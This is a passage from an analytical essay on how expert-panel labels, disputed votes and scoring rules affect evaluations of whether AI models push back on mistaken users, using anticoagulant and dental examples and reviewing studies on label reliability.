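The jury also had an easier task than adjudicating a disputed case, because each model received the panel's diagnosis and reasoning and was told to treat them as the truth. The equivalent in a pushback evaluation would be telling a model that the man on apixaban was mistaken and asking whether the assistant corrected him. The jury's performance suggests that models can help with that kind of scoring, but it is much weaker evidence that they could decide whether skipping one dose was a mistake.

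A fairer test of an AI adjudicator would withhold the panel's answer and include cases that experts can't settle. Two separate human panels would label the same cases, and researchers would compare how often the adjudicator matched each panel with how often the panels matched each other. An adjudicator that did well on this test could still share the experts' mistakes. It might also reproduce the majority's view of professional standards and ignore a reasonable minority.

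Rouillard and colleagues found no sign that the jury favored models from its members' own companies, whereas the German study did find such a bias. The studies used different models, scales and comparisons, so it isn't clear why the results differ. Organizers who want to use an AI adjudicator should check for this bias on their own cases.

For now, models seem more useful for choosing which cases people should review. The South African team also had the jury compare AI diagnoses with those made by the hospitals' doctors. The physician panel was more likely to disagree with the hospital's diagnosis when the jury gave lower safety scores in this comparison. A model could similarly flag user plans that experts had labeled too quickly, and people could decide whether to change the labels.

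## How disputed labels change an assistant's score

Two researchers can agree on everything two assistants did and still disagree about which did better, because they count the disputed cases differently. Suppose a panel of nine experts labels the user as mistaken in all 100 cases of a pushback evaluation. They are unanimous in 60 clear cases, such as the three-day stop, and split five to four in 40 disputed ones, such as the skipped dose. Assistant A pushes back in 54 clear cases and 36 disputed ones. Assistant B pushes back in all 60 clear cases but only 20 disputed ones.

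| Scoring method | Assistant A | Assistant B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, all 100 cases | 90 | 80 | A |
| Clear cases only | 90% (54 of 60) | 100% (60 of 60) | B |
| Share of experts supporting each action | 75.8 | 80.0 | B |

Under the third method, pushing back in a disputed case earns 5/9 of a point and going along with the user earns 4/9. In a clear case, pushing back earns a full point and going along earns nothing. A's score is 54 + 36 × 5/9 + 4 × 4/9 = 75.8, and B's is 60 + 20 × 5/9 + 20 × 4/9 = 80.0.

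Scoring by majority label gives a five-to-four label the same weight as a unanimous one. A's 16 extra objections in disputed cases then outweigh the six clear mistakes it let pass, which puts A ahead of B. A could lose that lead with a different panel. If five-ninths of all qualified experts would call the user mistaken in each disputed case, a second panel of nine would reverse about 15 of the 40 labels. A's score would fall to about 78 on average, while B's would stay at about 80.

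Scoring only the clear cases assumes that the disputed ones can't show which assistant is better. It also leaves less evidence. The assistants behaved differently in six clear cases, all in B's favor. If they were equally good, a result that lopsided in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

Scoring by vote share keeps every case but gives the disputed ones little weight. Whether the assistant pushes back or goes along changes its score by a full point in a clear case but only a ninth of a point in a disputed one. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that penalizes errors more when people agree more about the right answer. If the penalty is the margin of votes, A loses 6.4 points for its errors and B loses 2.2.

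Assistant A also pushed back in exactly 90% of each group, so it may object to nine users in ten, whatever they say. This test can't rule that out because it contains no sound plans.

### Whether a vote share measures acceptability

Vote-share scoring gives an action that four of nine experts support four-ninths as much credit as one that all nine support. But these experts voted on whether the user was mistaken, not on what the assistant should have done.

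If the organizers let the experts mark more than one reply as acceptable, the five who consider the user mistaken accept only pushback, and the other four accept either pushback or going along. All nine experts then support pushback, and four also support going along. If each reply earns credit equal to the share of experts who accept it, A scores 91.8 and B scores 88.9, so A is ahead again.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare making raters pick one answer with letting them pick every reasonable one. They were choosing among five language models to judge whether online comments were toxic. When they used the usual method of comparing each model with a single human label, they selected a model that performed about a third worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

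Vote shares also don't reflect how serious each error is. An unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds to answer, but a missed warning could contribute to a stroke. If organizers treat the vote share as the probability that the user is mistaken, they can weigh the two errors differently. A then has the lower expected harm whenever missing a mistake is more than about 2.5 times as bad as objecting needlessly. B's lead under vote-share scoring therefore depends on treating the errors as roughly equally serious, which seems wrong for anticoagulants.

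A smaller problem is that even a unanimous vote of nine doesn't prove that the whole profession agrees. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, adds one imaginary vote to each side before calculating each side's share. A nine-to-zero vote becomes 10/11, while three-to-zero becomes 4/5. The adjustment lowers both assistants' scores, to 71.1 and 74.5, but leaves B ahead.

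### Why an expert would not score 100

An expert who wasn't on the panel would almost certainly score below 100 against its majority labels. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, model such an expert as someone who agrees with the majority label as often as the panel's members did. For a mixture of cases, the expected score is the average level of agreement:

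expected score = (60 × 1 + 40 × 5/9) / 100 = 82.2%

The panel's own members would also average 82.2, because four of the nine are outvoted in every disputed case. Under the model, an outside expert has less than a 1% chance of scoring 90 or more. A's score of 90 is therefore higher than an expert would normally get, but A could have reached it by objecting to nearly everyone.

The model assumes that experts answer independently and that the panel's vote shares match those of the wider profession. Elangovan and colleagues compared its predictions with real doctors' performance on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labeled each image for 12 findings, and three others had read the same images. When all five agreed, the other three matched their label 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the predicted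 60%. An adjudicator who settles a split doesn't remove this uncertainty, and Elangovan and colleagues recommend counting the adjudicator as one more opinion.

Their results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why it helps to report levels of agreement separately:

| Radiologists agreeing on the label | Images | Accuracy of outside radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
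| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The radiologists outscored the model by only 5 percentage points on the 50 most disputed images but by 26 on the unanimous ones. A test made up of similarly disputed images would have made the model look nearly as good as a radiologist.

The results for enlarged hearts show a larger effect, but the evidence is weaker. Elangovan and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of real findings a reader catches with the share of the reader's alarms that are correct. Across all the images, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66. On the unanimous images, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. But only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart. The reported rates imply that Gemini 3 found four of them and raised 13 false alarms, so a few images had a large effect on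 its score.

In the two-assistant example, an outside expert would match about 22 of the 40 disputed labels, compared with 20 for a coin toss. Those cases can hardly distinguish expertise from guessing, even when two assistants' scores differ widely.

An AI system can still score higher than an expert is expected to. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier work by Richie and colleagues in which models outscored people, with an F1 of 67% against 57%. They say such results are unsurprising when labels are uncertain, because chance alone can put a model a few points ahead. A system may also score higher because it has learned which answer usually wins the vote, whereas an individual expert sometimes holds the minority view.

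*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a possible case, in which an automatic judge and four people rated 168 images. The judge's kappa with the majority was 0.729, while pairs of people averaged 0.531. This comparison favors the judge because a majority is less erratic than any one person. In a fairer comparison, the judge had a correlation of 0.698 with the average of all four people, while each person had a correlation of 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. The judge still did slightly better, but this doesn't show that it understood the images better than the people.

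Under vote-share scoring, the maximum score is 82.2, because even an assistant that always chose the more popular action would earn only 5/9 in each disputed case. B's 80.0 is therefore close to perfect. *Scruples* (2020), a dataset of people's judgments about who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes, also includes an estimate of the best attainable score. Publishing the maximum score beside the results would keep readers from treating 100 as the target.

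These limits also affect how organizers should describe a score. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) discuss medical AI tested against doctors' readings. They quote a definition of a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition. It can be a widely accepted gold standard or a proxy that closely tracks patients' outcomes. If researchers use anything less, Chen and colleagues say, they should report "agreement" with the comparison method and avoid words such as "accuracy". By that rule, organizers should say that A agreed with the panel's majority in 90 cases. Calling it "90% accurate" would imply that the panel was right in all 40 disputed cases.

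### When the label is simply wrong

Some labels are plain errors that no expert would defend. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports many such errors in MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether AI models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. One such score is HAS-BLED, which estimates the risk of bleeding on anticoagulants. For the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes and scripts did the calculations.

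Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the 1,047 test labels without seeing the originals. The copies agreed closely enough to give a new label in 887 cases. In 220 of those, the new label differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the copies concluded that the label couldn't be calculated from the notes. Based on these 286 cases, Ye and colleagues claim that at least 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or impossible to calculate. An earlier check, in which the model could see how the original labels had been produced, flagged 26.6%.

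Physicians then calculated the scores for 50 of the cases with the largest discrepancies. They agreed with the new label in 37 and with the original in 10. This supports the new labels, but it also makes "at least" slightly too strong. If the original labels were right in a fifth of the 286 cases, about 22% of the test labels would be wrong. But the 160 cases without a new label may contain further errors.

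In a later revision, Ye and colleagues graded four leading models from February 2026 on the 887 relabeled cases. The models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised ones. The original labels may have understated the models' accuracy by less than that, because most of the revised labels came from an AI model, and other models may misread cases in the same way. The comparison also left out the cases on which the five copies couldn't agree, which were probably harder.

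The errors fell into three groups. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. The third group was questions with no valid answer, such as one that asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. The dispute over skipping one dose of apixaban is different because each side can cite official guidance.

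In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) reports finding more than 20 errors in the benchmark's formulas. One was a misspelled variable name that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. But his list also includes replacing one version of a liver score with a newer one, and he notes elsewhere that several versions of that score are valid. Choosing between them is more like choosing a professional standard than correcting an error.

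He also examined 58 questions that a strong model still got wrong after receiving the formulas. He attributed 19 failures to the labels or the scoring and 29 to the model, and found 10 too ambiguous to decide. He worked alone with help from AI models, so another reviewer might sort the cases differently. The division is still useful because only the first group requires correcting the benchmark. Ye and colleagues couldn't measure real disputes among physicians because only one physician reviewed each of their 50 cases.

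*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) similarly distinguishes errors from "acceptable variation". As with an oversight, the people who gave an erroneous label would probably withdraw it once someone showed them the relevant passage.

Errors in clear cases can do more damage than disputes, because organizers rely on those cases most. Suppose that in the six clear cases where A didn't push back, the experts had worked from a faulty summary and the users were right. With corrected labels, A would lead by 96 to 74 on all the cases, by 100% to 90% on the clear ones, and by 81.8 to 74.0 on vote share. Rechecking unanimous labels can catch such errors. Rechecking a random sample of them would be fairer than rechecking only the cases that A failed, which can raise A's score but never lower it.

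### Keeping every vote or publishing one label

The best argument for keeping every vote is that nobody can recover the votes from a majority label. Readers who have the votes can calculate all the scores in the first table and try other rules. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) adds that when people systematically disagree, the distribution of their answers represents their opinions far better than any single answer does.

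Using the votes can also make rankings more stable. If a randomly chosen expert leaves the panel of nine, an average of 22 of the 40 disputed cases become ties. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed some of the raters and checked whether the ranking of AI systems changed. Their own method estimates each rater's reliability and gives partial credit when the right label is uncertain.

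Partial credit gave more stable rankings than majority voting on a dataset of judgments about chatbot answers, where raters were unanimous only 16.6% of the time. Both methods gave perfectly stable rankings on a dataset where raters were unanimous 78.4% of the time, but that dataset compared only two systems. Majority voting was slightly more stable on a small set of medical summaries. Partial credit therefore seems most useful when raters disagree often. It could matter for medical tests, since physicians split on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench.

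A stable ranking can still be wrong. The method of Bonagiri and colleagues assumes that each answer has a true quality, which raters perceive with varying reliability. If two groups of experts hold different professional standards, the method may treat the smaller group as unreliable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the method could hide genuine minority views.

Critics can also point out that vote shares look more precise than they are. If five of nine randomly chosen experts say the user is mistaken, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would say so runs from about 21% to 86%. Some votes may also reflect oversights or guesses about missing facts, which would show only in the experts' written reasons.

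One argument for a single label is that an assistant has to act. When experts split five to four on whether it should push back, it must still do one or the other, and a company deciding whether to release it may need a definite pass or fail. A single label also makes sense when the organizers have deliberately chosen a standard. If they want assistants to follow the Scottish dental guidance, an expert who prefers the FDA's text is applying a different standard from the one being tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns, though, that when experts can't apply a rubric consistently, a model trained to match one of them may learn "an unstable convention".

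A single headline score also makes it harder for developers to choose a flattering scoring method. In the example, A's developer would advertise its score under majority labels, and B's would advertise its score under vote shares. But organizers can prevent such selective reporting by naming the main score in advance, while still publishing the votes. Besides objecting or going along, an assistant in a disputed case could explain that professional advice differs, and organizers could score whether it did so accurately.

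A more serious objection is the number of judgments a panel requires. The 900 judgments in the example would be enough to give 900 cases one label each. That larger test would estimate an assistant's average performance more precisely, but readers couldn't tell which cases were disputed. Asking two experts about each case and adding others only when they disagree would take fewer judgments than using nine throughout. But two randomly chosen members of the panel would agree on 44% of the five-to-four cases, so about 18 of the 40 disputed cases would look clear.

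For most pushback evaluations, the best compromise is probably to base the main score on the clear cases and report the disputed ones separately. The main score then uses labels that most experts would defend, and readers can still see how the assistant behaves when experts disagree. If the organizers care most about preventing harm, they may reasonably want assistants to push back in disputed cases too. They should present that as their own policy, because a five-to-four vote doesn't establish that pushing back is right.

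### What to publish

Because the decision rule can change a label, readers need to know which one the organizers used. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists review each of 1,100 chest X-rays to compare labels from individual readers, majority votes and panel discussions. A pushback evaluation should publish at least the following:

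| What to publish | In the two-assistant example |
|---|---|
| Every vote, under a code instead of the expert's name | Nine votes per case, from before and after any discussion, with reasons |
| The exact question | "Was the user's plan mistaken?" or "Should the assistant have pushed back?" |
| The decision rule and when the organizers chose it | Simple majority, fixed before voting, with any rule for ties or abstentions |
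| Exclusions | How many cases the organizers dropped, why, and how the experts had voted on them |
| Separate results for disputed cases | A: 54 of 60 clear and 36 of 40 disputed; B: 60 of 60 and 20 of 40 |

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting the number of cases at each level of agreement, the number of experts per case and the share of positive labels (here, "user mistaken"). That share would show that the example contains no sound plans. They consider separate results essential when overall performance falls below 80%, but the threshold is hard to justify. They say a random guesser has a 2% chance of reaching 80% on 30 yes-or-no cases, but the correct figure is about 0.07%. A and B score 90 and 80 on majority labels, so neither falls below the threshold, yet their order depends on how the organizers count the disputed cases.

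## What an adjudicated label certifies

An evaluator who reports that an assistant "went along with 20 mistaken users" is also claiming that those users were mistaken. The votes and the decision rule explain how the panel reached its labels, but "user mistaken" can mean at least four things, some much easier to defend than others.

### Four readings of "user mistaken"

| What the label could mean | What has to be true | What could refute it | What an evaluator may then say about an assistant that didn't push back |
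|---|---|---|---|
| The user was in fact wrong | There is a fact to be wrong about, and the panel got it right | Better evidence, such as a trial or a missing fact about the user | It went along with a false belief or an unsound plan |
| Most relevant experts would say he was wrong | The organizers defined the relevant experts and recruited a fair sample of them | A new sample of the same kind of experts, most of whom disagree | It went along with a plan that most such experts would reject |
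| The plan falls below an accepted standard | The standard covers this user, and the panel applied it correctly | The text of the standard, or an exception that applies to him | It went along with a plan that falls below that standard |
| This panel, under this rule, reached this decision | The records of the votes and the rule are accurate | A recount | It went along with a user whom this panel labeled mistaken |

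All four statements are probably true of the man who plans to stop apixaban for three days, but not all of them are well supported for the skipped morning dose. If five of nine experts vote "mistaken" in that case, a recount will confirm that the panel decided so by simple majority, and the plan does depart from the Scottish guidance. But a five-to-four vote is weak evidence of what most experts think, and it hardly shows that the man would have been better off taking his tablet.

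Researchers sometimes give a panel's decision a name that overstates what it establishes. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) uses the term "adjudicated ground truth" for the result of a weighted vote. Two senior stroke physicians and four medical students voted on cases in which an AI model and non-expert staff had extracted different information from medical reports. Each physician's vote had a weight of 0.7, and the students' votes had weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

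The two physicians have a combined weight of 1.4 and the four students 0.8, so the physicians win whenever they agree. With equal votes, four students who agreed would outvote them four to two. A tie at 1.1 to 1.1 is also possible if the physicians split and the most advanced student opposes the other three. Giving physicians more weight is sensible, but calling the result "ground truth" hides that choice.

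A recorded label can also differ from what most of the labelers thought. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a dataset of emotions in which the official label for one statement was "approval", although most of its labelers didn't think approval matched. This can happen when labelers choose from a long list and the rule requires only a few matching votes.

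To test whether most experts would agree with a label, organizers have to ask experts who didn't help assign it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports such a check on 120 X-rays from two public collections. Two radiologists each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. In 40 of the 47 cases where the radiologists disagreed with each other, one accepted the label, while the other saw no abnormality or couldn't make out the disease. The result is a good reason to check a panel's labels with outside experts too, although these weren't panel labels and two radiologists are too few to represent the profession.

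### From votes to truth

The best-known argument that a majority vote is evidence of truth is the 1785 jury theorem of the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet. It concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach a correct majority. As the group grows, that probability approaches 100%.

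Suppose five experts are each right 70% of the time. All five are right in 16.8% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and exactly three in 30.9%, so the majority is right in 83.7%.

Independence is the difficult condition. Suppose a shared false assumption makes all the experts wrong in 20% of cases. To keep each expert's overall accuracy at 70%, they must be right 87.5% of the time in the other 80%. A majority of five is then right in 98.4% of those cases, but in only 0.8 × 98.4 = 78.7% of all cases. However many experts the organizers add, the majority is still wrong in the 20% of cases where everyone makes the same mistake:

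| Experts on the panel | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared error in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| 25 | 98% | just under 80% |

Panelists who vote in private can still make the same mistakes, so their errors aren't necessarily independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, explain that this can happen because people have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. Anonymous forms would keep nine dentists from copying one another, but the dentists might all still assume that the man takes apixaban to prevent a stroke, when in fact he takes it because he had a clot in his lung two months ago.

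Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe a trial in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, and even an ideal juror would draw the wrong conclusion. In their model, as the jury grows, its chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. The model fits a panel that labels written cases especially well, since every expert reads the same message.

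The same reasoning shows how confident an evaluator can be after seeing a vote. Suppose the user is equally likely to be mistaken or not before anyone votes. In Condorcet's model, only the difference in votes between the two sides matters, so a five-to-four vote gives no more evidence than one expert's opinion. The last column below uses Dietrich and List's model and assumes that the message points to the wrong answer in 20% of cases and that each expert has a 70% chance of interpreting the message as an ideal reader would.

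| Votes for "mistaken" and against | Chance he is mistaken, independent errors | Chance he is mistaken, message misleading in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 70% | 62% |
| 7–2 | 98.6% | 79.1% |
| 9–0 | 99.95% | just under 80% |

A court that required 95% certainty could never convict on evidence like this. Dietrich and List point out that when the evidence is too weak to meet the standard of proof, even a unanimous jury of ten million wouldn't justify a conviction.

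These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows how often panels share an error in pushback evaluations. But they still give another reason to supply missing facts before adding experts.

### When there may be no fact to find

Jury theorems also assume that one answer is correct, whatever the group decides. This makes sense for empirical questions, such as how much three days without apixaban raises the risk of a stroke. But whether less bleeding justifies a small increase in that risk also depends on values, and critics doubt that every such question has a correct answer. If a question has none, it makes no sense to say that an expert is right about it 70% of the time, and a large majority shows only that many experts share a preference.

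Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the theorems don't need a fact independent of human beings. A human-made standard will do, provided it doesn't depend on who is in the group, what they say to one another or how they vote. Organizers can therefore set one before the panel meets. They might define a plan as mistaken if it departs from SDCEP's 2022 advice, or if no responsible dentist would approve it. The experts can then be right or wrong about whether a plan meets that definition.

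Stipulating a standard narrows what the label certifies, though. An evaluator who stipulates the Scottish guidance can say that an assistant accepted plans that departed from it, but needs further evidence to say that those plans were unsafe. A dentist who prefers the FDA's text could accept every label and still object to the choice of standard. Some cases may also remain unsettled, since the Scottish guidance leaves some judgments to the dentist.

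Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives professional standards a larger role. His example is counting plasma cells in bone marrow to diagnose multiple myeloma, where the World Health Organization's criteria require that at least 10% of cells be plasma cells. When two hematologists disagree about a borderline cell, he argues, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A model's 94% match with such labels therefore measures its agreement with a particular consensus on a particular sample, which is not the same as matching clinical reality 94% of the time.

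Gitau is right about the score, but that doesn't make consensus the only standard for judging a label. The patient's disease will progress or not, whatever the hematologists call the cell, and later tests may show whose judgment was more useful.

Some labels are easier to check than others. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers at a US hospital evaluated five AI tools for radiology. One tool classified abnormal areas on mammograms as benign or malignant, which a biopsy can often check. Another estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Bone age has no absolute measure, and physicians compare the X-ray with different atlases, even within one hospital.

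All five tools had scored well against experts' labels, but none met expectations in the hospital's own trials. Lebovitz and colleagues think this happened because the labels recorded experts' conclusions but not the practical know-how behind them. Differences in patients or equipment might also have contributed, and an observational study can't easily separate these causes. Still, good agreement with expert labels didn't guarantee that a tool would be useful.

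The skipped dose is more like bone age than a mammogram, because the outcome wouldn't show whether the man's plan was reasonable. He could have a stroke the next day even if it was.

### Two oncologists and one set of definitions

*OpenMTB-Audit* shows how a label can be faithful to a definition without settling a clinical question. Each of its 500 invented lung cancer cases proposes a drug and has one of four reference labels. Neither of the two oncologists who labeled 50 of the cases had seen the reference labels. Oncologist A still matched them all, while Oncologist B's 34 matches were unevenly spread:

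| Reference label | Definition | Matched by Oncologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | The drug lacks support for this mutation or cancer | 19 of 20 |
| Partially Supported | The drug fits, but the patient's condition or history calls for an oncologist's review | 8 of 10 |
| Supported | The drug fits, and the necessary information is available | 6 of 10 |
| Insufficient Information | At least one critical fact is missing | 1 of 10 |

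The oncologists nearly always agreed about which drugs were unsuitable. In the seven disagreements caused by missing information, oncologist A followed the definitions and required the patient's previous treatments and performance status, a rating of how well the patient copes with daily life, while oncologist B considered the molecular evidence sufficient. Three other disagreements involved the drug crizotinib, and the answer depended on whether a drug only had to be approved or had to be the best choice. In two more, the patient's performance status was poor, and the definitions required a review, but B considered how well patients tolerate the drug.

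A's perfect score is good evidence that an independent oncologist can apply the definitions as the designers intended, although 50 matches out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% on similar cases. The score is much weaker evidence that the definitions are clinically right. If they had required a fact that doctors don't need, an oncologist who followed them would still have matched every label.

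The team built a program that applies fixed rules without a language model, and it reproduced 91.2% of all 500 labels. On the 50 cases that the oncologists reviewed, its kappa with the labels was 0.833, compared with 0.553 for B, an experienced oncologist. The program had an advantage, because the team refined it after reviewing those cases and designed the labels, evidence base and rules together. The team acknowledges that the program's performance isn't independent clinical validation. But its closer agreement with the labels strongly suggests that matching them mainly requires following the rules.

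B's 16 departures don't show that the labels are clinically wrong. B may have had good clinical reasons in some cases and overlooked a definition in others. The patients are invented, so there are no outcomes to check the labels against. Researchers could test whether the labels reflect clinical judgment by asking several new oncologists to follow the definitions and several others to judge the cases as they would in their own clinics. If only the first group reproduced the labels, "Insufficient Information" would mean only that a required field was empty, and a good oncologist might still be able to decide.

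An evaluator who used OpenMTB-Audit could say that an assistant departed from the audit's definitions, but would also have to defend those definitions to say that the assistant gave bad clinical advice.

### Who was on the panel, and where

A claim about "most relevant experts" depends on who counts as relevant. A label from Scottish dentists may describe Scottish practice well but American practice badly. The man's location matters because dentists in Glasgow and Chicago might follow different guidance on the skipped dose. Organizers should say where the experts practice and which users the label is meant to cover.

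Labels from elite hospitals could reflect an excellent standard and still describe ordinary practice poorly. Specialists there may see unusual patients or have colleagues down the hall whom a local dentist would have to wait weeks to consult. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, note that people may regard labels from these hospitals as the best ones.

Adding less knowledgeable members can make a panel less accurate. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, so the organizers would do better to rely on the best expert alone. In practice, they rarely know anyone's accuracy on disputed cases, and job titles are only a rough guide. Mixing backgrounds is a reasonable precaution, because experts who trained in different places are less likely to share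 a false assumption.

Högberg and colleagues recommend building several sets of labels for the same task and comparing the results. They describe a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged these into five broader types, a newly trained model reached 92%. The better set of labels depends on which distinctions matter when choosing a landing site, and neither is the true one. For a pushback evaluation, organizers could report an assistant's score against a British panel's labels and against an American panel's. A large gap would show that the score depends heavily on local standards.

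Later users also need to know what the panel did when it was unsure. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a well-known mushroom dataset whose creators put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" category. That is a sensible precaution for deciding what to eat, but the dataset no longer shows which mushrooms were known to be poisonous. A panel that records "user mistaken" whenever it can't rule out danger creates the same problem. Its label means "mistaken, or not known to be safe", and an evaluator who reports it as just "mistaken" overstates the evidence.

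### When a label should expire

Changes in professional advice affect a label differently depending on how it is read. It will always be true that a particular panel voted "mistaken" on a particular day. It will also remain true that a plan departed from SDCEP's 2022 guidance, although evaluators can't call that guidance the current standard once a new edition replaces it. A claim about what most experts think can become outdated even if no new document is published. And if a trial later shows that the user's belief was correct, the label was wrong from the beginning, however carefully the panel worked.

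Outdated labels are a particular problem because they penalize assistants for having current knowledge. Suppose SDCEP began to recommend skipping the morning dose before a simple extraction. An assistant that knew the new advice would agree with the man and be marked wrong, while one that relied on the old advice would be marked right.

Benchmarks can preserve old decisions for a long time. Högberg and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1990s shrank a set of handwritten digits to 28 by 28 pixels because computers were limited. Thousands of later systems still work only on images of that size.

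Each label should therefore carry the date of the vote, the version of any guidance the experts used and a review date. A new guideline, a major trial or a change in a drug's official label should trigger an earlier review. For example, a panel that met in 2024 couldn't have used the FDA's April 2025 text on apixaban, so the organizers would need to check whether the relevant passage had changed. SDCEP's conditional recommendations need more attention than settled facts, such as that apixaban doesn't block vitamin K.

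When a review is due, the organizers can leave the case out of the main score and ask experts to judge it again without seeing the old label. They should keep the old label in the archive so readers can still interpret scores published before the change.

### Why a mistake doesn't always call for a correction

Even if the user was wrong, whether the assistant should have corrected him also depends on the stakes and on what the assistant could have known.

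Suppose a man tells an assistant that he will skip his morning apixaban before a complex extraction, as SDCEP generally recommends. He doesn't mention that he had a clot in his lung two months ago, which means he shouldn't interrupt the drug without written instructions from his cardiologist. A panel that knows his history could correctly label him mistaken. The assistant had only his stated plan, which matched the guidance. It might have been better for the assistant to ask about recent clots, but it would be unfair to say that it ignored an error that was evident from the conversation.

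OpenMTB-Audit records separately whether a recommendation is sound and whether the system should refer the case to a person. The results suggest that judging soundness and knowing when to refer are different skills. The rule-based program reproduced 91.2% of the soundness labels but had an F1 of only 0.688 for referrals. GPT-4o with a checklist reproduced only 74.0% of the labels but had an F1 of 0.884 for referrals. The designers chose the referral targets too, so these scores don't show which system would serve patients better.

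An assistant should also sometimes ask the user a question when the panel's label is "not mistaken". Suppose that missing a dangerous plan is ten times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, and that asking would prevent the harm. The assistant should ask whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Most experts wouldn't call a user mistaken on a 9% chance, and their label could be correct.

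An evaluator who has only the label "user mistaken" can report that the assistant didn't challenge a plan the panel rejected. To report that the assistant should have challenged it, the evaluator needs a separate judgment from experts who saw only what the assistant had seen and who considered the downsides of a question or warning for the user.
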